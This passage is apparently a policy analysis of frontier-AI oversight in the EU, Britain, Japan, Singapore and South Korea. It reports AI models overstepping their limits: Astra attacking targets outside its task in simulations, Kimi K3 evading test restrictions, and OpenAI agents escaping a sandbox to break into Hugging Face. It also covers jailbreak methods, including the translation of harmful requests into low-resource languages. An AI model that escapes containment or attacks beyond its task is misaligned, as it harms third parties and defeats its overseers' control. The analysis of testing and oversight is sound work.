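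Dialogue suits a small office, and engineers may be more candid in a meeting than in a reply drafted by lawyers. But outsiders cannot tell whether a dialogue led to a safer model or only to a better-written report. In a letter, a group of researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind it, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the office to focus on the few developers with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident.

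The Commission's record on online platforms is mixed. It opened a case against X in December 2023, four months after the largest platforms' main duties began, but did not fine the company until December 2025. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Nearly every developer the AI Office supervises closely is American, so any serious order could become a trade dispute.

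### Models in use before release

Suppose an American company finishes training a model in January, lets its engineers use it for eight months and releases it in Europe in September. California's law expressly covers the risk from those eight months, but it is unclear whether the AI Act does.

The best argument that the AI Act covers models used only inside a company comes from Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The recital exempts some models used purely for internal processes, but says that systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes the same view. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) adds that engineers seldom use a model on its own, and instead build it into tools with permissions and access to files. The Act could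 apply if staff in the EU use such a tool or receive its output.

The Act, however, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. A company could argue that engineers who use a model to build its successor are doing research. Apollo Research responds that the separate exemption for scientific research covers only models developed and used solely for that purpose, and that work to improve a product is not purely scientific. It still considers the question open.

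Apollo's reading is persuasive for a company with engineers in Paris or Dublin, but much weaker for one that keeps a model and everything it produces in San Francisco. Moreover, a recital helps a court interpret the law but cannot create a duty on its own. Developers that have signed the Code have promised to test during development, which narrows the gap, but a company that has not signed could wait for a court or legislators to settle the matter.

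### Models that stay outside Europe

A foreign developer can avoid the Act's duties by keeping a model off the European market. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next Llama model that handles both images and text from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The decision is weak evidence that safety rules drive developers away, because Meta's dispute was mainly about personal data. But it shows that a company can forgo European customers for one product.

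If a developer withholds a model from the EU, people there will find it harder to misuse, but Europeans will not be protected from misuse elsewhere. They could also end up knowing less about the model, because the AI Office would have no clear right to test it. The EU's leverage depends on how much revenue a developer would give up by withholding a model, so it is probably greatest over companies that sell to European businesses.

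The Act applies to a developer that publishes its weights for download in the EU, including a Chinese one, although a recall would not reach copies that people already have. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that people who modify a model become legally responsible as its provider only in exceptional cases. The guidelines use a third of the original training compute as a rough test, but someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that.

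### Did the law change what developers do?

Most of the practices in the Code existed before it. When it was published in July 2025, the leading American developers were already defining dangerous capabilities, testing for them and publishing reports with new models. The companies that signed it were largely those that needed to change their practices least. Four months after the duties began, Chinese developers still had not published frontier safety policies, so the law had not visibly led them to adopt the practice.

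xAI is the best case for a real effect. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and missed its own deadline of May for a final version. It signed the safety chapter at the end of July and published the final version on 20 August, less than three weeks after the legal duties started. The timing is suggestive, although xAI was also under public criticism that summer over offensive posts by its chatbot.

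The law has also made it harder for companies to abandon their safety promises. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause, but Article 55 still requires it to assess and reduce systemic risk. A developer in Europe can rewrite its promises, but the AI Office receives the new version and can ask whether it still satisfies the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as a minimum standard, which seems about right.

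The evidence so far suggests that the EU mostly turned existing practice into law. Nobody has publicly identified a model that a developer delayed, restricted or made safer because of the AI Act. The records of the compliance dialogues may contain such cases. The AI Office could publish a list of the changes that developers made after talking to it, without naming companies or revealing how to attack a model.

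## What can Britain's testing institute do without legal powers?

Unlike the EU's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has plenty of skilled testers but no power to demand access to a model, order a developer to fix one or block a release. Developers let AISI test their models because they find the results useful. In 2026 its access also came to depend on the goodwill of the White House.

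### A research team inside government

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He recalled them saying that the pace of progress surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That November he announced the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security. Loss of control remained a concern, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

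AISI has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, according to Associated Press figures in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. It has more than 100 technical staff and also funds outside researchers. Adam Beaumont, an interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Some other leaders came from the companies AISI tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead a governance team at OpenAI. Hiring from these companies is hard to avoid, but it brings the risk that AISI will come to serve their interests.

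AISI is a research organisation within a government department, not an independent agency. That helps its warnings reach people who can act on them. From August 2025 Leung also advised the prime minister and reported directly to him, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). But ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain also control the body that tests those companies' models. Parliament has less influence over AISI than ministers do. In a September 2026 letter published by UK Parliament, a Commons committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting.

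Developers give AISI early access under voluntary agreements and face no penalty for refusing. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the institute test a model before release. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had published joint evaluations of one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

Developers benefit in return, because government institutes have national security information that companies lack, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the American think tank CEPA. A company may know that its model can explain a step in making a pathogen, but not whether the difficulty of that step is what has been stopping terrorists.

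### From early access to a published result

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, shortly before OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026. The Cabinet Office confirmed this in a statement quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

The published results cover a version of Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off. These classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's work for signs of hacking, and they could have hidden what Astra can do. The testers ran Astra as an agent in a simulation, where it could do no real damage, and recorded whether it stayed within the task they gave it.

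A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people rely on, so one successful attack can affect many victims. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%.

The newer model was more than four times as likely as the older one to overstep its instructions in this way, which is relevant to loss of control as well as to cybercrime. This comparison is more informative than the rates themselves. They do not measure how often customers would see such behaviour, because the released version has its classifiers on and real networks differ from simulated ones.

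AISI's results appeared on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. The earlier joint evaluations also came out after the models they tested, four weeks later for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about two weeks later for OpenAI's o1. Developers can see AISI's findings sooner, while they can still make changes, but the public learns of a danger only once the model is in use. OpenAI alone decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

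### What the tests have found

Most older cyber tests give a model one puzzle at a time. A real intruder must complete a long series of steps, and a mistake at any of them can end the attack. AISI therefore built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts prove that the model could complete all the steps, but are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result provides little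 evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded bank, but it is worrying for a small firm with weak security.

The finding quickly became part of a government warning. The trade association techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) linked AISI's work on Mythos to a letter that the ministers Kendall and Jarvis sent to companies on 15 April. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), said that new models could do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. AISI could help the people Mythos might harm to prepare, even though it could not restrict the model.

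AISI also tracks trends across developers. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology summarised two years of AISI's results in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

| Measure | Earlier | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks completed | Under 9% (2023) | About 50% |
| Hour-long software tasks completed | Under 5% (two years before) | Over 40% |
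| Time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak | Minutes | Several hours |

A universal jailbreak is a general way around a model's safety rules. The last row shows a roughly 40-fold improvement between successive generations of models. But AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested, and a hostile government could easily spare the few hours of expert work needed.

At the time of that summary, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 AISI put the doubling time at under five months, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. A five-month doubling time raises yearly growth from about 2.8 times to about 5.3 times. If that rate held, models could handle tasks about 28 times as long by the end of the two years a law might take to pass.

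AISI doesn't need permission to test a model whose weights are public. It was free to examine Kimi K3, the Chinese model that got around the restrictions of its test environment in August, but by then anyone else could download the model too.

### What developers changed

The clearest evidence that AISI makes models safer comes from the developers. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI had given AISI prototypes of its safeguards and versions of models that did not refuse harmful requests. In response to the reports, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies and trained its classifiers further.

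Anthropic published a similar account that month. AISI had found a universal jailbreak so effective that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just patching the one weakness. AISI and its American counterpart had also found ways to disguise forbidden requests to get them past Anthropic's filters.

Both accounts come from companies with a reason to look cooperative, but they describe specific changes, and a fix made for British testers protects users everywhere. They are also about the easiest cases for voluntary testing, because developers want their safeguards to work and improving a filter is a much smaller burden than postponing a major release. Neither company described delaying or cancelling a release because of what AISI found. This evidence suggests that developers act on AISI's advice when it is easy to follow, but it gives much less reason to think they would accept a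 finding that delayed a release by six months.

### The access dispute of 2026

AISI's dependence on others became public in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given it Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, then wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. In the letter, which Kelly (2026) quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, de Zoete acknowledged that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1 but said it still tested some of the world's most capable models before release, including Astra. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

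On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the American government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources only as a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first and treated every new frontier model this way.

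| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 | De Zoete, on the record |
| Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations | Anthropic, on the record |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | De Zoete and the Cabinet Office, on the record |
| The White House asked both companies to wait for an American review | Two unnamed sources in Politico and an unnamed British official in Bloomberg |
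| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Nobody on the record |
| AISI had access to Gemini 4 Argon in October | Britain's AI minister, on the record |

The British official's confirmation, reported in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, makes the central claim more credible, because the official had little reason to invent something embarrassing to Britain. Anthropic also announced that it was coordinating with the American government to give more domestic and international partners access, according to enikos.gr's Greek report *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. The announcement confirms that Washington helped decide who got the model, but not that it singled out AISI.

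Even a request would have been hard to refuse. In June the US government had used export law to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July it was choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, described this as AISI resuming its tests of frontier models. But it is not clear that testing had stopped, since ministers never confirmed a general loss of access and AISI had published its Astra results two weeks earlier. The announcement also didn't settle the dispute, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and the only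 model Narayan named came from Google. He said he was confident that access would continue, but that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The bill that has not arrived

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article, complained in December that competing priorities had delayed the bill. A year later, under a new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, the government had still not introduced a bill. Narayan (2026) told Byrne's committee in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without committing the government to any of them.

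That month, a committee chair asked ministers, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee was concerned with human rights in general, so the bill it wanted could cover biased hiring software as well as catastrophes.

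The most detailed plan is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee has a Labour majority and includes Conservatives and Liberal Democrats. It found ten gaps in British safeguards. Britain has not defined which risks are unacceptable. It has no legal right of access to models, no independent check on developers' safety claims and no requirement for evidence of safety before release. Controls on training and internal deployment are too weak, as are safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse. Developers do not have to report incidents, and no authority can halt a dangerous model. The last two gaps are in liability and whistleblower protection.

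The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a model's deployment, and suspend a service. The power to pause training would go further than the EU's explicit powers, which concern the market.

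Keeping the regulator separate is meant to protect AISI's relationship with developers, because an engineer may speak less freely to a tester who can also suspend the product. ControlAI, a campaign group, had proposed turning AISI into the regulator, which would have been simpler and quicker. Under the committee's plan, the engineer would still know that AISI advises the regulator, so the separation would help only if the law said clearly when AISI had to pass on a finding. AISI should at least have to report a finding when it believes a release could cause mass deaths.

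Committees cannot compel the government to legislate. Ministers normally reply to their reports within two months, which would be by mid-January 2027.

### A warning and a reply

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned the prime minister on 29 November, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Burnham read passages to a Commons committee the next day, and his office put the letter on GOV.UK. The directors thought that, if present trends continued, AI might outgrow people's ability to supervise and control it, though they said they were very unsure. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human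 control, calls for global action*.

Government scientists rarely warn a prime minister so bluntly in public. AISI's place inside government helped the warning get a response from Burnham within a day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Burnham set out four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and using AI for good while keeping it from bad actors. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies.

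The prime minister also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. But he did not announce a legal duty to accept that help. In October the government had promised amendments to a cybersecurity bill on reporting serious AI incidents, which would partly fill one of the committee's ten gaps.

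Byrne asked whether developers would go along with the four principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the leading companies had told him government needed to intervene.

### Would legal powers cost Britain its access?

The argument for leaving AISI without legal powers is that developers already share material with it voluntarily. OpenAI gave it unfinished safeguards and unrestricted models, and De Zoete credited "trusted relationships" for AISI's ability to test the models that mark the biggest advances. Companies might share less if a regulator could use the material against them. They could also delay releases in Britain, which is a small market.

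A law can require access to some of this material, as the EU's rules do, so getting it need not depend on trust. A law is less able to secure informal help in knowing where to look. Losing that help would matter, but the loss would have to be large to outweigh a real power to act. If a law doubled the chance that officials who knew of a danger could stop the model in time, the country would still be better off unless the loss of trust cut its chance of detecting the danger by more than half.

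British history also counts against the idea that legal powers destroy cooperation. A statute backed the Alkali Inspectorate's private talks, just as a regulator backed the American nuclear industry's own inspectors. AISI is unusual in relying on cooperation without either kind of backing.

The dispute over Mythos 5.1 is a weaker argument for a law than it seems. Access granted as a favour can be withdrawn, which makes it a poor basis for national safety, but a British rule about models on sale in Britain would not have applied to this model, because Anthropic had kept it from everyone outside the United States. A rule that claimed to cover it anyway would have required an American company to defy its own government to satisfy a foreign regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself noted that most of the leading models come from companies beyond Britain's legal reach.

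A law would do more for the models that Britons use. Parliament could make independent testing a condition of release in Britain and let the new regulator suspend a service when AISI and the developer disagree about its safety. The law could also cover Google DeepMind's staff and offices in London, including their internal use of unreleased models, although Google might move some of that work abroad. For a model that an American company keeps in the United States, Britain would still need the US government's consent, which no British law can require.

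## What do the lighter approaches of Japan, Singapore and South Korea achieve?

Japan, Singapore and South Korea, like Britain, depend on foreign companies for frontier models. Japan and Singapore rely mainly on soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and standards that carry no direct legal penalty. South Korea has a binding statute, but its fines are small and the government has promised a grace period until at least January 2027.

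| Country | Main instruments | Strongest tool against a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025) and business guidelines | Official advice, possibly made public |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks and testing tools | No general AI law, but some powers over online platforms |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | An order to stop a violation, backed by a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |

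None of the three governments is publicly known to have delayed or restricted a model because of a catastrophic risk. They have had some influence on foreign companies over other harms, and Singapore has brought American and Chinese safety researchers together.

### How guidance can bind without a fine

Since 2020, Japan's economy ministry has published reports promoting an approach it calls "agile governance". Under this approach, the law sets broad goals and leaves the methods to guidelines. Companies and officials repeatedly analyse the risks, choose safeguards, check how well those safeguards work and revise the guidelines, instead of waiting for a new statute.

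The ministry's AI guidelines for business, published jointly with the communications ministry, follow this pattern. The first edition came out in April 2024 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. According to the Japanese company TIMEWELL, the new version is the first to deal explicitly with AI agents and with AI that controls machines. Two years is quick for a government, but the cyber tasks that models can complete alone become about five times as long every year at the rate Britain's AISI measured in early 2026.

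A company may follow a guideline even if it faces no fine for ignoring it. If the guideline advises developers to have outsiders test a model before release, for example, a bank may refuse to buy an untested model, or a ministry may require the test for a public contract. Japan's Digital Agency has had procurement guidelines for generative AI since May 2025. Officials can also warn companies that a law will follow if they ignore the advice.

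Japanese ministries have long used a more direct method, administrative guidance, in which an official asks a company to do something that the law does not require. In 1965 the trade ministry asked steelmakers to cut production, and Sumitomo Metal refused. The ministry threatened to limit the company's imports of coking coal, and Sumitomo gave in. A 1993 law now forbids officials to punish a company for declining such a request. As the Sumitomo case shows, guidance could work well when the ministry controlled something the company needed. An American frontier developer wants Japanese customers, but it does not depend on the ministry for supplies as Sumitomo did.

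Guidelines can also matter in court. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) advised companies that following the Japanese guidelines may reduce scrutiny of their directors after something goes wrong with AI. A shareholder could argue that a careful director would have followed the official guidelines. This gives Japanese companies a reason to use AI carefully, but it has much less effect on a developer whose directors and shareholders are in California.

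### Japan's power to ask

Japan's AI Promotion Act became law on 4 June 2025. Its English translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), contains no penalties. Article 7 requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures, and Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16, the government studies cases where misuse of AI has infringed people's rights and interests, then gives companies guidance and advice.

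Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide, adds that the government may publish information about a company that breaks its obligations. The Act does not mention naming companies, so this power probably rests on a phrase in Article 16 that lets the government take "other necessary measures".

The Act is a weak basis for preventing a catastrophe. The dangers it lists are crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Developers do not have to tell anyone about a new model or test it, and no official can order them to withdraw it. The Act's main strength is its access to political leaders. The prime minister chairs its AI Strategic Headquarters, and all the other ministers are members. According to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, a council of around forty officials from different ministries sits below the Headquarters, so a warning that reached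 the council could soon reach ministers.

Japanese officials have twice put public pressure on foreign developers. In October 2025 the government asked OpenAI to stop its video generator, Sora 2, from infringing the copyright of Japanese cartoons, and a minister raised the possibility of using the new Act. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to improve its controls after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people without their consent.

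Both companies changed their products, but it is hard to credit Japan with the changes. OpenAI had already promised copyright holders more control before the formal request, and X was under pressure from Britain, California and several other governments in the same week. Both cases also involved pictures that anyone could see online. If a company in San Francisco found that an unreleased model could help make a pathogen, officials in Tokyo would not know about it and so could not object.

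Japan set up an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside a public agency for information technology. The institute develops evaluation methods, standards and guidance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. TIMEWELL reports that the cabinet's AI plan of December 2025 sets a target of 200 staff for the institute, about the size of its British counterpart. More testers might eventually help, but the Act gives them no right to see a model, so they would depend on developers' goodwill, as British testers do.

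### Singapore's tests and meetings

Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and rules for particular industries (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). It published its first model framework for AI in 2019, one for generative AI in 2024 and one for agents in January 2026. The agent framework advises companies to limit what an agent can access, make named people responsible for it and require human approval at important points.

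The government also provides tools for following its advice. Companies use AI Verify, launched in 2022, to check their own systems with software tests and a checklist of procedures. The toolkit does not set a pass mark or guarantee that a system is safe. In 2023 Singapore added a sandbox in which developers, customers and testing companies could try ways of evaluating generative AI. A later pilot matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

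The pilot shows real participation, since organisations spent time and money on tests that nobody had ordered. It also helps create an industry of independent testers, which the EU needs for its outside evaluations. But the pilot tested finished applications, such as a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports. A hospital that checks whether the summaries are accurate has no reason to check whether the underlying model could attack a power grid, and probably has no access to the model's weights.

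Singapore uses legal orders as well as persuasion. In September 2025 its police used a 2023 law on online crime to order Meta to act against scams on Facebook that impersonated government officials, or risk a fine of up to S$1 million. The government can therefore give orders to a large foreign technology company when it has passed a law to do so, and the absence of a similar law for dangerous models is a policy choice.

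More unusually, Singapore has persuaded American and Chinese researchers to agree on what AI safety research should cover. It held the first meeting in April 2025 and another in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the results of the second meeting and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. The steering committee included Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan and Brian Tse.

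The participants called for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and for ways to check oversight that developers have handed to other AI systems. They also wanted developers, before releasing a model's weights, to find out what the model could do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. A companion report lists ten principles for managing agents, including giving them as little access as possible, making their actions traceable and being able to interrupt them.

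In the autumn of 2026, China's TC260 and three American agencies also advised giving agents as little access as possible. Staff of the Chinese think tank CAICT had contributed to the Singapore report. The overlap is encouraging, but it does not prove that the meeting influenced anyone, because computer-security engineers have recommended minimal access since the 1970s.

Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU AI Office contributed to the document, but nobody from the US federal government, DeepSeek, Moonshot or xAI did. Everyone contributed in a personal capacity. Casper and Mindermann described the document as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". They added that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers needed stronger incentives to use them. Singapore can help researchers agree on a test, but it cannot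 make OpenAI or Alibaba delay a model that fails it.

### South Korea's statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials called the Act's safety duty for the most powerful models a world first. That claim is doubtful, because the EU and California already had such duties in force. But the Korean duty has an unusually clear purpose. *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*, a report in the Korean newspaper 경향신문, explains that legislators had loss of control over highly advanced AI in mind.

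A developer covered by the duty must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The duty applies only to models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations of compute, ten times the European threshold, and that meet further conditions.

When the Act took effect, the government said that no model in the world met this standard. On compute alone, that was probably wrong, because Epoch AI had estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The extra conditions may explain the government's answer. The country's main rule on catastrophic risk therefore applied to no model when it began, and the ministry does not appear to have named one since.

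The sanctions are also weak. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation, but the fine for ignoring an order is at most 30 million won. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion is roughly 15,000 times as much. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim notes that the grace period of at least a year covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines, although the ministry has kept exceptions for grave cases such as deaths. The duties themselves still apply. The ministry rejected calls to suspend them, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025).

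Foreign developers provide the best test of compliance so far. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and large companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative. *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (이, 2026), a lawyer's column, lists the triggers for this requirement, including worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (about $680 million) or an average of one million Korean users a day. The representative submits the safety results to the ministry, and the law treats the representative's violations as the developer's own.

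In January, OpenAI and Google both met the criteria for having to appoint a representative, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). By 7 August only Anthropic had registered one, ZDNet Korea reported, and the ministry was planning to meet the other companies before the end of the year. Officials and developers were already in informal contact, but after six months most of the companies had not carried out one of the easiest duties in the Act. The fine is a flat 20 million won (about $14,000). The lawyer thought this left no room for a lenient first penalty, but the amount would be trivial for Google.

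Korean companies have mostly been worrying about other parts of the law. By September, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions, 212 of them about transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). The country's main business federation complained that it was unclear whether the duties cover AI that a company develops and uses internally (조, *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의*). This uncertainty matters for catastrophic risk. The federation wants a clear exemption for ordinary office tools, which is reasonable, but the ministry should word it narrowly enough to exclude frontier models used internally.

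Supporters see the slow start as a strength. Frederico Costa, who works on AI policy in the region for Amazon's cloud business, praised South Korea for using the first year to explain the law before enforcing it (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*). Amazon benefits from light enforcement, but his argument is reasonable for labelling rules, because a company that misunderstands them can correct its mistake later. It is weaker for dangerous models, where an early mistake might do harm that can't be undone.

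Legislators noticed the gaps and introduced nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits on an agent's permissions in advance. The amendment that cleared the cabinet in October instead requires government projects to share their AI training data, Newspim reported.

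The budget also reflects the government's priorities. South Korea's science ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, a 224-fold difference (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). How much testing the country can do depends more on the absolute amount than on this ratio. The safety and trust money, about $22 million, is more than twice the budget of the American testing centre, although it has to cover many kinds of AI safety.

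Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's deputy prime minister and science minister, defended the emphasis on growth in September, arguing that slowing down is completely different for a leading country than for one that is catching up (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*). He is right that a Korean pause would do little about the most dangerous models, which are American. But that is a reason not to slow Korean developers, not a reason for such weak rules on foreign models.

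### What a country can add when the models are foreign

These governments have the most control over the potential targets of an attack. South Korea cannot inspect a training run in California, but it can require a Korean power company to repair its software quickly and practise working without its computers. Casper and Mindermann gave such preparation its own chapter in 2026 because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They recommended repairing software weaknesses faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA, both of which any country can do without a developer's permission. Screening could stop someone who already has a model's instructions for making a pathogen.

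South Korea's Act provides a legal starting point for this with a separate category of "high-impact" AI, which includes some systems used in energy, drinking water and nuclear plants. Companies decide whether a system belongs in the category and can ask the ministry to check. By mid-September the ministry had received only about ten such requests, according to Seoul Shinmun, so officials may know little about which systems run critical services.

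Testers in Asia can also find weaknesses that English-speaking teams miss, and fixing these would protect users everywhere. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong. When they could try several of these languages, they got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of the requests, compared with about 11% for widely used languages. Newer models are probably better protected, but the result still suggests that Singapore could do useful work on the smaller languages of Southeast Asia. Japanese and Korean are likely to be better protected than those languages.

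Outside their AI laws, Japan and South Korea also have influence through the chip supply chain. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply essential materials and machines for making chips. Japan showed that it can control this trade when it restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Neither government has made supplies conditional on AI safety. Doing so would reduce their own companies' sales and anger the US government, but it is the only leverage either country has that could affect a training run abroad.

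Soft law fails when a developer has little to lose by ignoring a request, or when nobody outside the company can see the danger. Both are likely in the worst cases, such as when a foreign company uses a dangerous model internally without telling anyone. Even a binding law would be hard to enforce in such a case, but it could at least require developers to report incidents involving the models they sell in the country. ZDNet Korea reported in November that Australia, which also has no frontier developer, had begun work on legislation to make risk assessments and incident reports compulsory.

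## How did each arrangement handle the AI agent break-ins of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents from several developers got into computer systems nobody meant them to reach. No one is known to have been hurt. The incidents are the closest thing to a common test of the national arrangements because they show who noticed a dangerous failure, who was told about it, and whether any official could make the developer explain it.

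### How long each discovery took

The largest incident involved OpenAI and the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards off, in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's report, the core of the attack began on 8 July and the attack peaked from 11 to 13 July (summarised in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

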